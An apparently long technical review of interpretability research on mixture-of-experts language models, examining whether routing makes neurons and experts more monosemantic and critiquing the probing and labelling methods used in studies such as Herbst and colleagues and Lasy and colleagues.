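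Fitting a layer to replace a trained one is also an easier test than pretraining, because the original layer supplies a complete target vector for each token and the rest of the network does not change in response. Oldfield and colleagues needed 480 million tokens per layer, whereas Monet's pretraining took 100 billion. The result from Oldfield and colleagues shows that a sum of sparsely chosen experts can approximate a trained layer. It does not show whether training from scratch, where the pressures of cross-entropy apply in full, would produce such experts.

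### Meanings that belong to combinations

*Interpretable by Construction*, a 2026 status report on LessWrong, describes an attempt to pretrain a model of this kind, building on PEER and Monet. Its experts are single neurons grouped into pools, and a router first chooses among the pools. Pools formed around code, biomedical text and academic citations without any labels. The author says the project has not shown that single experts are monosemantic or explained how an expert's function produces its effect on the output. The models have fewer than a billion parameters, and each trained for under a day on one or two GPUs.

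Storage, at least, may be manageable. *Research Log*, a set of notes on the same two architectures, reports that PEER weights can be stored at eight bits without loss and at four bits with minor degradation. At four bits, a million experts with 2,048 stream components would take about two gigabytes per layer.

A commenter on the status report raises the more basic objection that superposition can move from single units into combinations of them. Suppose one expert active alone means "dog", a second active alone means "cat", and both active together mean "bird". Two experts then represent three things, and a reader who had labelled each expert from passages where it was active alone would misinterpret the combination that means "bird". Cross-entropy rewards such codes because they let a fixed number of active experts convey more. The commenter suggests training against a fixed target instead,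 such as the predictions of a larger model.

The model allows up to 12 active experts per layer, which leaves plenty of room for codes like this. The proposed test for them is whether pairs of experts are active together more or less often than independence would predict. That test would raise many false alarms, since perfectly monosemantic experts for "biomedical text" and "citation" would also tend to be active together. A better test would be to collect the passages where both experts are active and check whether the two separate labels still describe those passages.

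## Neurons inside the experts of ordinary language models

MoE-X, PEER and Monet are special designs that few people use. If routing alone made neurons cleaner, the benefit would already appear in the MoE models that developers build for efficiency. In a study published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Herbst and colleagues compared six MoE models with six dense ones and concluded that neurons inside experts are consistently less polysemantic. This study is the main evidence for the claim in trained language models, but several of its design choices favour the MoE models.

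### Twelve models and 58 concepts

Herbst and colleagues used k-sparse probing, in which a simple classifier predicts a concept from only $k$ neurons. The 58 concepts they probed for were 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX such as superscripts and denominators, 20 elements of code such as loops and imports, and 10 properties of the text such as containing a digit or starting with a capital.

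For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. For an MoE model, they kept only the tokens that the router had sent to the expert under study. They trained each probe on three quarters of the remaining tokens and scored it on the rest. They did this for every layer, every expert and seven values of $k$ from 1 to 64. For each concept, they kept the score of the best layer and expert.

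Each pair matches a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model by active parameters. OLMoE-1B-7B is paired with OLMo-1B, and Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen3-4B. The other four pairs combine models from different developers, such as Mixtral-8x7B and Pythia-12B. The OLMo pair is the closest match. Both models have 16 layers and use 8,192 neurons per layer on each token, but OLMoE's router selects them from 65,536.

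### Higher scores for single neurons

The MoE models scored higher in every pairing and on nearly every concept in all four categories. The gap was largest at $k=1$, where a single neuron in the best expert often gave a nearly perfect $F_1$. The average scores were all between roughly 0.80 and 1.00, so the best single neuron in a dense model was often a fairly good detector too.

The gap between MoE and dense scores may shrink as $k$ grows because dense models spread concepts over more neurons, but the ceiling at 1 would also shrink it. If the dense model reaches 0.97 with 64 neurons, no other model can beat it by more than 0.03. Any advantage that raises the MoE scores will therefore show up mostly at $k=1$, whatever its cause.

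To check whether total size explained the result, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE with the dense OLMo-7B. The two have about the same number of total parameters, and OLMoE still scored higher. They say the dense model has seven times as many active parameters, although OLMoE has 1.3 billion active parameters, which puts the ratio closer to five. The comparison is good evidence against the idea that bigger models simply have cleaner neurons, but it doesn't show that routing is the cause, because the models differ in other ways.

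Finally, Herbst and colleagues compared the MoE models with each other and found higher scores in those with sparser routing. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of them. All the scores in this trend fall between about 0.90 and 1.00. In their preprint, they called the reduced polysemanticity "a direct result of architectural sparsity". They softened this in the conference version, saying that sparsity explains the results better than total parameter count alone.

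### What the router has already sorted

Herbst and colleagues had a reasonable motive for discarding the unrouted tokens. They wanted to measure the representation inside the expert, and in the running model a neuron has no activation on a token that its expert never receives. They acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. But this makes the probe's task easier, and they gave the dense models no equivalent filter.

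If a neuron responds to both German text and organic chemistry, as in the earlier example, the router can send one of them to other experts. The neuron can then score perfectly for the other, although the same weights would get a mediocre score in a dense model. This may not matter to someone interpreting the model as it runs, since the neuron really is inactive on text routed elsewhere. But the neuron would then score well because routing hides its second meaning, whereas Herbst and colleagues claim that routing encourages the model to give concepts their own neurons.

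The filter also changes the balance between tokens with and without the concept, and $F_1$ is sensitive to that balance. A probe that answers "yes" to everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share $p$ of tokens with the concept, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

With the original balance, $p=0.5$ and this useless probe scores 0.67. Suppose the router sends an expert 40% of the tokens with the concept and 2% of the others. The expert then receives 1,000 tokens with the concept and 50 without it, so $p$ is 0.95 and the same probe scores 0.98 without using information from any neuron. Even if an expert receives only two tokens with the concept for every one without it, the probe scores 0.80.

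Herbst and colleagues do not describe rebalancing the tokens after the filter. If they did not rebalance them, choosing the expert with the highest $F_1$ would tend to select experts for which the router had already done most of the classification. Many of their concepts are easy for a router to detect, since the token alone is enough to identify a digit or a capital letter.

Scoring on all 5,000 tokens gives a very different result. The expert never receives 60% of the tokens with the concept, so answering "yes" on every routed token gives a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.40 and an $F_1$ of 0.56. This score is also biased, because it penalises an MoE model for dividing a concept among several experts, even if each detects its share perfectly. The two scores measure different things, and reporting precision and recall separately on all tokens would cover both.

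### The best of thousands of experts

The MoE models also had more neurons to search. From the published configurations, the totals for the two models of equal size are

$$\text{OLMoE: } 16 \times 64 \times 1{,}024 = 1{,}048{,}576, \qquad \text{OLMo-7B: } 32 \times 11{,}008 = 352{,}256$$

If scores followed the normal distribution used earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.10, tripling the size of the pool would raise the expected best score by only about 0.02.

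The way Herbst and colleagues chose neurons increases the MoE models' advantage. At $k=1$, they probed only one neuron from each dense layer or expert, the one whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept. OLMoE therefore had 1,024 candidates for each concept, while OLMo-7B had 32.

Picking the neuron with the largest difference in averages can miss the best one. Suppose one neuron averages 5 with the concept and 3 without it, but varies by about 4 from token to token. Another averages 1 with the concept and 0 without it, and varies by only 0.1. The second separates the tokens almost perfectly, but the method picks the first because its difference is 2 rather than 1. In a dense layer of 11,008 neurons, one neuron with large activations can keep all the others out of the test. In a layer divided into experts, it can exclude only the others in its own expert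 of 1,024 neurons.

The scores of the MoE candidates are also noisier because they are based on fewer tokens. If an OLMoE layer spreads the 5,000 tokens evenly, each expert receives 625, and its test set has about 156, compared with 1,250 in the test set for a dense layer. Herbst and colleagues report scores on tokens that the probe did not train on, which prevents one kind of overfitting. They don't mention checking the top-scoring candidate on a further set of tokens or requiring a minimum number of tokens per expert, so the best of many noisy scores will be too high.

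Both problems grow as routing becomes sparser.

| Model | Experts used per token | Routing ratio | Experts searched | Neurons searched | Test tokens per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 256 | 3.7 million | 312 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 0.12 | 768 | 2.2 million | 156 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 0.12 | 1,024 | 1.0 million | 156 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 6 of 66 | 0.09 | 1,848 | 2.8 million | about 115 |
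| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4 of 65 | 0.06 | 3,055 | 4.7 million | about 78 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.06 | 6,144 | 4.7 million | 78 |

The last four columns are calculated from the configurations, and the token counts assume even routing. The number of neurons does not follow the routing ratio. Mixtral has more than three times as many neurons as OLMoE, so a larger pool of neurons cannot explain the trend. However, as the routing ratio falls, the number of experts rises steadily and the test sets get smaller.

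Suppose that every candidate neuron in every model has a true accuracy of 0.85 and that the errors are independent. The best measured accuracy would then be about 0.87 in OLMo-7B, 0.90 in Mixtral, 0.93 in OLMoE and 0.98 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Noise alone would therefore produce the order that Herbst and colleagues found. Real candidates differ widely in quality and share many of the same tokens, which would make the effect of noise smaller. Still, the trend can't count as evidence for sparse routing until someone reproduces it with equal numbers of candidates and equal test sets.

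The trend would be fragile in any case because it rests on only six models. Mixtral is the only one at 0.25. It also has by far the largest experts, with 14,336 neurons each, and is the only model that Herbst and colleagues ran with weights rounded to eight bits.

### Differences in training

The paired models were also trained differently. OLMoE's published checkpoints extend to about 5.1 trillion tokens, and Herbst and colleagues do not report or adjust for how much text each dense model saw. This could matter, because neurons in the chess models of Yang and colleagues kept getting cleaner after the loss had levelled off. Mixtral also uses the gated SwiGLU activation, while Pythia-12B, the dense model it is paired with, uses GELU. In the chess models, a gated layer scored lower than plain GELU, so this difference might lower Mixtral's score relative to Pythia's.

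The paired models differ in depth, but the mixture-of-experts model is not always the deeper one. GLM-4.7-Flash has 47 layers in which to find a good neuron, while its dense partner has 28. OLMo-7B, the dense model in its pair, has twice as many layers as OLMoE and still scored lower. The appendices add two more pairings and describe the models and concepts in detail, but they include no control for training data, depth or the number of candidates.

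The dense Qwen3 model in the comparison is a base model, whereas several of the MoE models have been trained as assistants. This difference is probably harmless. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked neurons by their importance on various kinds of text and tracked the rankings during training. The median correlations between neighbouring checkpoints were 0.84 to 0.94 in pre-training and above 0.99 in the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant, so those stages seem to change little about which neurons matter.

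### Signs of a real effect

None of these objections proves that the advantage is spurious. The chess experiment avoids the most serious one, because its coverage measure does not restrict the test to tokens routed to one expert, and ordinary routing still raised coverage somewhat. That result has other problems, including a larger pool of neurons, but it suggests a modest real effect.

Zhou and colleagues offer some evidence that neurons within an expert specialise beyond what routing alone produces. They studied six MoE models, three of them similar to models that Herbst and colleagues used. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the routing weight and the length of its output vector, then combining the results over many tokens. They selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer by this score for each of nine kinds of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese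 and code, some in two formats.

Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Routing alone could produce some of this, because the same kind of text tends to go to the same experts. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the overlap expected if each expert supplied as many top neurons as it actually did, but those neurons were picked at random. For example, if an expert with 1,024 neurons supplies 200 to each sample, random picks would give about 39 in common. The actual overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points above this baseline, so the samples share particular neurons as well as experts.

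This is still far from one meaning per neuron. On average, only 28% to 40% of the top neurons for one kind of text were top neurons for that kind alone. Some of the overlap does not imply multiple meanings, since two of the nine kinds can cover the same subject in different formats. But even a neuron that matters only for medical text could respond to several unrelated medical concepts. All six models use routing, so the study cannot show whether neurons in dense models specialise less.

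Herbst and colleagues' own probes have the same weakness. They show that some neuron detects a concept well, but not whether that neuron also detects other concepts. Herbst and colleagues don't report testing each concept's best neuron on the other 57 concepts, which would have been a simple check. In an appendix, they count how many experts in each layer score within 95% of the best for each concept. In the models with many experts, the count is sometimes in the dozens for a single layer. Either the concept has neurons in all those experts, or it is so easy to predict that almost any expert scores well.

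### Probing without the router

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Output Dilution*, bypassed the router's selection by running all 1,024 experts of OLMoE on every text. The texts were 240 pairs of sentences, one with moral content and one without. For 1,020 of the experts, a probe on the expert's output classified held-out sentences with more than 75% accuracy, and in the best layer the accuracy exceeded 84% for every expert. The router barely distinguished the two kinds of sentence, with routing probabilities differing by at most 1.8 percentage points for any expert.

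An expert can therefore score well on a concept without specialising in it, probably because its input vector already contains the information. A high score from the best of 1,024 experts is little evidence of specialisation unless the typical expert scores much lower.

Reblitz-Richardson also probed whole layers of OLMoE and of OLMo-2 1B, a dense model from the same developer. The best layer of each classified 95 of 96 test sentences correctly (99.0%), showing no sign of an MoE advantage. This doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues, because the probes could use all 2,048 components of a vector, and a dense model can hold the same information while spreading it over many more neurons. Reblitz-Richardson also fed each expert the average vector of a whole sentence, which the expert would never receive in normal use, and did not establish that the two models had the same training data.

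Later work has cited the original result without testing it. For example, *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions it only as the finding that led Herbst and colleagues to label whole experts. No one seems to have published a replication of the neuron comparison or a version with matched training data.

### A fairer comparison

Researchers could settle some of the doubts by running the existing models, without training new ones. They could divide each dense layer at random into blocks of 1,024 neurons, which would give OLMo-7B more than 300 candidates for each concept instead of 32. They could also test the dense model on the same pieces of text that OLMoE's router sends to the winning expert. A probe that uses only the router's choice of experts would show how much of the classification is due to the router.

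Showing that routing is the cause requires training new models on the same text in the same order, with the same depth and number of active neurons, and with several random starts for each design. To test the trend, one would train the same architecture with different numbers of active experts and leave the rest unchanged.

The fairest score would multiply each neuron's activation by its expert's routing weight, set it to zero for tokens the expert does not receive, and include all tokens at their natural frequencies. Researchers would draw equal numbers of neurons from each model, choose the best on one set of text and score them on another. They should also report results for larger values of $k$, counted across the whole layer, so that a concept with one monosemantic neuron in each of eight experts is not mistaken for one spread over eight polysemantic neurons.

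Two more models would help explain any remaining advantage. One is a dense model with as many neurons as all the experts combined. It would take a lot of compute to run, but if its neurons were just as clean, the benefit would come from width, as the chess results suggest. The other is an MoE model that assigns tokens to experts by a fixed random rule. If its neurons were also cleaner than a dense model's, sparsity would help even without learned routing.

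## Whether a whole expert has one meaning

OLMoE has about a million neurons in its experts but only 1,024 experts, so reading the model one expert at a time would be far less work, provided that each expert has a meaning. Developers' first findings conflicted. In 2024, the Mixtral team counted how many of each expert's tokens came from each part of the Pile, a text collection that includes scientific papers, code and web pages. They found little variation by subject and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic. The OpenMoE team found that routing depended mainly on the token itself, regardless of context. By contrast, the OLMoE team reported that text from different domains went to clearly different experts.

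Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suspect that Mixtral's experts specialise so little because of upcycling, and that OpenMoE had too little training. When they placed the word "apple" in everyday text and in code, gpt-oss-20b routed it to mostly the same experts in the first layer and to increasingly different ones in later layers. Token identity therefore explains routing at most partly in this recent model.

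### Labels from the strongest passages

Herbst and colleagues consider both the topic view and the token view incomplete. They argue that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They reason that if an expert consists mostly of single-meaning neurons and the router sends it related inputs, its combined output should have a describable function. The premise about single-meaning neurons depends on their probing of individual neurons, which has the problems already described.

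Herbst and colleagues used automated explanation to label each expert. They scored each passage from the Pile by the greatest length that the expert's output vector, multiplied by its routing weight, reached on any token. They then gave a language model the 20 highest-scoring passages and the three tokens that the expert promoted most where its output peaked. They found those tokens with the *logit lens*, which multiplies an expert's output by the matrix that the expert's own model uses to turn its final residual stream into next-token scores. The language model wrote a one-sentence label and, in a second call, judged whether the label fitted each of 20 other passages. The expert was active in ten of these, and other experts from the same layer were active in the other ten.

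Researchers labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 1,100 in all. Most labels had an $F_1$ above 0.8. One OLMoE expert completes chemical word endings such as "-amine", another closes LaTeX environments and a third continues patents and legal documents. An expert in Qwen3 responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

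Unless the expert in the Iranian example is almost idle, its label describes its strongest cases and omits nearly everything else it processes. Qwen3 runs eight of its 128 experts on each token, so an expert with an average load receives one token in 16. Iranian districts can account for only a tiny fraction of those tokens.

The scores are also easier to reach than they look. Always answering "yes" scores 0.67 on a balanced test, as in the probing study. Suppose a label fits 80% of the passages that use the expert and 20% of those that don't. Its $F_1$ is 0.80 on a balanced test, but 0.55 if 15% of the passages use the expert, a proportion closer to an expert's real share of tokens.

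### Trigger words and target words

A label can describe an expert's inputs correctly without describing its effect. Herbst and colleagues therefore tested 30 OLMoE experts, ten chosen at random from each of three layers. For each expert, Gemini 3 Flash Preview used the label to write 20 sentences, each with a *trigger* word, on which the expert should run, and a *target* word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers checked the sentences by hand.

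They then ranked all the experts in the layer by *direct logit attribution*, an estimate of how much each expert's output would raise the target word's score if later layers left that output unchanged. In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. In 80% of cases, the router did not choose the labelled expert on control sentences written for other experts in the layer.

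The 80% absence rate in the control result is no sign of selectivity. OLMoE runs eight of 64 experts per token, so an expert with an average load would be absent from 87.5% of tokens regardless of their meaning. The result on matched sentences is more informative, because an arbitrary expert would be among the eight that run only 12.5% of the time and would rank first even less often. The labels evidently identify real cases in which these experts act. But since the sentences came from the labels, the test could not reveal any other function. The researchers also didn't switch the experts off, so they measured only direct contributions and not effects that pass through later layers.

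### Narrow output from mixed experts

Herbst and colleagues also tried to measure specialisation without labels. They grouped the tokens of OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters by similarity. For each expert they compared its distribution over the clusters, $p$, with the layer's average, $q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

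KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The score is 0 if the expert matches the layer average and approaches 1 if the two have nothing in common. Each expert has two scores, one for the tokens it receives and one for the tokens its output promotes.

The output score rose sharply in the late layers and was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with ten. Herbst and colleagues conclude that late experts perform precise tasks rather than represent broad domains. However, finer clusters will nearly always raise this score, because merging clusters can hide a difference between two distributions but cannot create one. An expert that promoted a few narrow groups of words from each of ten unrelated subjects would score near 0 with ten clusters and very high with 5,000. The pattern therefore fits both an expert with one narrow function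 and an expert with many.

An expert can score 0.4 without favouring a narrow set of tokens, although they describe that score as a strong bias towards one. For example, an expert would score 0.40 if it matched the layer average on clusters making up 40% of the layer's output, which is not a narrow set, and never promoted anything else.

### Experts as collections of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert typically serves many narrow topics with little in common. They call this *superposed specialisation*, in contrast to specialisation by domain. One of their reasons, described earlier, is that topics which seldom occur together can share an expert's neurons with little interference.

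They repeated the Mixtral developers' test on gpt-oss-20b, using about ten million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert and each part, they divided the part's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. A ratio of 1 means that the expert has no preference for that part. The model runs four of 32 experts on each token, so an expert with an average load that received every token in one part would have a ratio of 8 for that part. A few experts strongly preferred code or scientific papers, but most ratios were close to 1. This is evidence against the idea that experts specialize in broad domains, which Herbst and colleagues also reject. An expert for closing brackets or completing suffixes could easily have ratios near 1, so the test can't show whether an expert has one narrow task or many.

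### Load balancing as a cause

Lasy and colleagues' other reason is the load-balancing loss. Suppose a layer has eight experts and runs one per token, and training calculates the loss over a group of tokens that all come from chemistry papers. The loss is at its minimum only if the eight experts share these tokens equally, so it penalises sending them all to one chemistry expert. If the group instead contained eight subjects in equal amounts, the loss would also be at its minimum with one expert for each subject. Balancing over small groups therefore penalises specialisation by subject, but balancing over large, varied groups need not.

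Wang and colleagues give a geometric version of this argument. They write each token's vector as a shared part $\mu$ plus an individual part $\xi_i$, so that a router with matrix $P$ produces the scores

$$P h_i = P\mu + P\xi_i$$

The shared part of the tokens, $\mu$, pushes every token towards the same experts. A proof for small scores and a simplified loss shows that good balance requires $P\mu$ to have nearly the same value for every expert. $P\mu$ then adds nearly the same number to all the scores, which barely affects the softmax or the selection, so the router in effect ignores $\mu$. In a group of chemistry tokens, $\mu$ would contain whatever marks the text as chemistry. The next group might have a different $\mu$, and the router would have trouble finding any direction to use consistently.

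Wang and colleagues report that in experiments by Qiu and colleagues (2025), models balanced over small groups used the same experts for different topics, which fits this account. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) also treats reduced specialisation as a known drawback of balancing losses. Evidence from released models is less clear. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, the router suppresses the shared direction in later layers. Trinity-Mini and Moonlight balance their experts without such a loss, and their routers don't suppress the shared direction. But these two models were also trained with a different optimiser, and in Trinity-Mini the tokens' vectors don't become more alike with depth, so there is less of a shared direction to suppress.

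The effect of load balancing on a model's experts depends on how many tokens the loss covers at a time. OLMoE trained on batches of four million tokens, which must contain many subjects, so load balancing could explain its mixed experts only if the loss balanced much smaller groups within each batch. The batch size of gpt-oss is unpublished. Load balancing is therefore a plausible cause of mixed experts, but nobody has shown that it caused them in these two models.

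### Counting an expert's subjects

To test superposed specialisation, Lasy and colleagues needed a list of the features that lead the router to choose each expert. They took SAE features from the residual stream and estimated each one's effect on the *routing margin*,

$$m_i(x) = s_i(x) - \tau_i(x)$$

where $s_i$ is the expert's score and $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The router selects the expert when the margin is positive. Multiplying a feature's strength by the slope of the margin along its direction gives the approximate drop in the margin if the feature were absent. A feature ranks high for an expert if it raises the margin on tokens that go to the expert and does so less on other tokens.

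A language model described the features, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. The researchers counted how many clusters each expert's 20 best features fell into. They expected a count of 1 for an expert with a single domain and 16.6 for 20 features drawn at random. The average was 11.3 for layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for layer 15 of OLMoE, the deepest layer tested in each model.

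Both reference values are debatable. An expert for programming could have features for comments, imports, brackets and error messages, which might well fall into several clusters, so an expert for a single domain could score above 1. The random value of 16.6 is calculated for clusters of equal size. If five of the clusters held half of the features and the other 45 shared the rest evenly, 20 random features would fall into about 13.4 clusters. The experts may therefore be closer to random collections than the comparison with 16.6 suggests.

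Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to at most one expert, generally the one with the highest ranking score for it. They did this to isolate the signals that distinguish experts. The rule can change which features are on an expert's list, even though 32 experts with 20 features each use only 640 of the 131,072 in the gpt-oss SAE. Suppose 12 of an expert's 20 best features concern code, and eight of those score higher for another expert. The first expert loses those eight, and the next eight on its list replace them. If the replacements concern eight new subjects, the expert's count of subjects rises by eight.

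The rule could also lower the count. Features for punctuation or common words may support many experts but belong to clusters unrelated to those experts' main subjects, and the rule removes these features from all lists but one. Lasy and colleagues don't report the count without the rule, so we don't know whether the rule raises or lowers it. Recounting with shared features allowed would be an easy way to check. I wouldn't expect the count to drop from 11 clusters to one, but a change of several clusters wouldn't surprise me.

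### Descriptions built from many features

Lasy and colleagues then used the features to describe the experts, in a method they call *RouterInterp*. For each of an expert's 45 best features, they gave a language model passages where the feature was active and the router chose the expert, and others where the feature was active but the router did not choose it. The model combined these into one description of the expert. A second model used the description to judge whether new passages contained tokens routed to the expert, as 15% of them did.

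| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Labels from strongest passages (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

RouterInterp improves on the token list by about 65% on gpt-oss, although the conference abstract by Lasy and colleagues gives 77%. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the labels from the strongest passages were so narrow that they scored zero. The scoring model seems reasonably reliable, because its scores matched human ratings on 86% of 150 examples, while the raters agreed with each other on 81%.

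The descriptions are very mixed. One expert in the middle of gpt-oss responds to words for bruises and other injuries, code and mathematical notation, the endings of brand names, and diodes and resistors. Still, a score of 0.49 leaves a lot unexplained. On gpt-oss, fewer than half of the passages that the scorer matched to a description used the expert. Longer descriptions also cover more cases, so some of the gain over a one-sentence label comes from length.

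### Strongest cases and all cases

The two accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they describe different tokens. Suppose 5% of an expert's tokens are closing brackets in LaTeX, on which its output has length 10, and the other 95% are miscellaneous tokens on which its output has length 1. The 20 passages with the strongest output would all involve LaTeX, and a label based on them would be correct, but it would leave out the miscellaneous tokens, which account for about two thirds of the expert's total output by length. The label would help someone find the expert that closes brackets, but it would mislead them about whether that expert is safe to remove.

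They also differ in focus, since RouterInterp explains why the router chooses an expert, whereas Herbst and colleagues mainly want to know what the expert then does. An expert that closes open delimiters could receive LaTeX, C code and quotations, so its features would fall into several clusters even though it performed one operation. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs by content or by the operation they need. One of their experts responds both to C preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices, for which a common operation is hard to imagine. Comparing what the expert promotes on the two kinds of token would test for a common operation more directly than comparing the tokens it receives.

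### Domains among an expert's neurons

Experts that serve several domains can still contain neurons that specialise in one. Zhou and colleagues, who found that different kinds of text rely largely on different neurons, also examined how the most important neurons for each of their nine kinds of text were distributed among experts.

For this they kept only the neurons selected for a single kind of text. They called an expert *enriched* for medical text, for example, if medical neurons made up a significantly larger share of its selected neurons than of the whole layer's. If 10% of these neurons were medical across the layer and 30% were in one expert, the enrichment would be 3. On average, 13–23% of experts were enriched for any given kind of text, and these experts held 66–83% of the neurons exclusive to it. Across the nine kinds of text, the average expert was therefore enriched for between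 one and two.

Routing followed the enrichment to some extent, with median correlations of 0.37 to 0.67 across the six models. Enriched experts received a share of tokens that was 4 to 26 percentage points higher for their own kind of text than for other kinds. But they also processed other text, so they had domain preferences without clean boundaries. A researcher's conclusion would therefore depend on which of the two they looked for, which helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed.

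Some of the correlation arises because frequently used experts have more chances to accumulate high neuron scores. After Zhou and colleagues divided each score by how often the expert ran, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38. Uneven use may be common. Wang, Xu and colleagues report in *The Illusion of Specialization* that, in three models, a small group of experts received most of the routing weight in every domain they tested.

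The nine kinds of text also differ in format as well as subject. Zhou and colleagues compared written answers with multiple-choice questions in the same field and found that the neuron selections overlapped by 35%, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format. Some of what looks like medical specialisation may therefore be specialisation in a format.

### Routing as geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick doubt that expert specialisation is a separate phenomenon at all. A router is a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores:

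$$\lVert P h_i - P h_j \rVert \le \lVert P\rVert\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert$$

They prove a tighter version that gives most weight to the directions in which the data vary most, and confirm the pattern in five models. But tokens with very different vectors can also get similar scores and share an expert. On this view, text from different domains uses different experts because it has different vectors, and explaining the experts is at least as hard as explaining the vectors.

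The inequality would hold for an untrained router too, so it cannot show whether the groups have meaning. Their other experiments test that more directly. They ran three MoE models on solutions that 60 different models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the tokens. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of these experts, no more than one model's solutions to two different problems. The style of a solution evidently affected routing as much as the problem did.

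The last layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts when processing a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The routing for the two texts diverged once the model began generating its answer. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the prediction error on prompts by less than 10%, but did much more damage on generated text. An expert that looks unimportant or unspecialised on ordinary passages may therefore have a clear function during generation, which labels based only on the Pile would miss.

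### Following a token through several layers

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, accept that single experts are mixed and propose to interpret sequences of experts instead. They split each token's vector into a part that the router can read and a perpendicular part that cannot affect its scores:

$$h = h^{\text{vis}} + h^{\text{blind}}, \qquad P\,h^{\text{blind}} = 0$$

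In a model with 64 experts and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, the router's choice depends on a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. This subspace changes substantially from one layer to the next, so each layer sorts tokens by different properties. A series of expert choices can therefore be specific even though each choice is coarse, much as a few yes-or-no questions can identify one object among many.

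Ye and colleagues recorded the top-ranked expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with the same path, meaning the same sequence of top-ranked experts, often had related meanings. "Overseas" shared a path with two Chinese words for the same idea, and words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages shared another. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon followed visibly different paths depending on whether it appeared in a Python type annotation, before a list or in a time of day.

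To check that the visible part was responsible, they clustered the tokens separately by each part of the vector. At least 95% of the clusters were interpretable for each part, even the blind one, which doesn't affect the router's output. Ten tokens from a typical visible-part cluster included 4.3 distinct tokens, compared with 1.1 for the blind part, whose clusters mostly repeated a single word. The visible part therefore groups different words by function, which is more useful than recognising one word.

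Coherent paths are less surprising than coherent experts would be. Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, so tokens rarely share one unless their vectors are similar in all nine layers. The paths also record only one of the four experts that run at each layer. Even if every token on a path means "overseas", the path could contain only a small fraction of the tokens with that meaning. Paths could replace experts as units of interpretation only if most occurrences of a concept followed a small number of paths.

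## Where experts write their output

An ordinary MoE layer sums the output vectors of its chosen experts, so experts that do quite different things still write to the same output coordinates. In Mankash and colleagues' *Mixture of Wide Experts* (MoWE) layer, each chosen expert reads the whole input but writes only to output coordinates that no other expert can use. The design is meant to make the output coordinates readable, and it does not constrain the neurons inside an expert.

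### One coordinate per expert

The layer divides its $d$ output coordinates into equal slices, one per expert. If $S_i$ is the slice that belongs to expert $i$ and $T$ is the set of chosen experts, the output is

$$y_{S_i} = \begin{cases} g_i\,E_i(x) & \text{if } i \in T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The final language models have 768 experts and 768 output coordinates, so each expert writes to a single coordinate. The router picks 38 experts per token, so the other 730 coordinates of the layer's output are exactly zero. Each expert is a SwiGLU network with eight neurons that reads all 768 components of the residual stream.

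An ordinary MoE layer and the MoWE layer both have 6,144 neurons, of which 304 can be active on a token. In the ordinary layer, each active neuron can write to every coordinate. In the regrouped form of MoWE, $W_{\text{all}}\,z$, each column of $W_{\text{all}}$ has one non-zero entry, so only the eight neurons of one expert can affect a given coordinate.

With so many small experts, the router needs more computation than the experts it chooses. Scoring 768 experts takes about 590,000 multiplications per token in each layer, while the chosen experts need 467,000. A dense layer can run 455 neurons for the same computation.

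A less strict way to keep experts apart is to penalise overlap during training. Kim (2026), in *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, penalised similarity between the experts' input matrices in a small model that runs two of eight experts. The squared cosine of the angle between the two chosen experts' outputs averaged 0.57 without the penalty and between 0.56 and 0.59 with it. The matrices had been almost perpendicular from the start, which evidently didn't stop the experts from producing similar outputs. By construction, MoWE's experts cannot overlap within a layer, so their lack of overlap is not evidence that a coordinate has one meaning.

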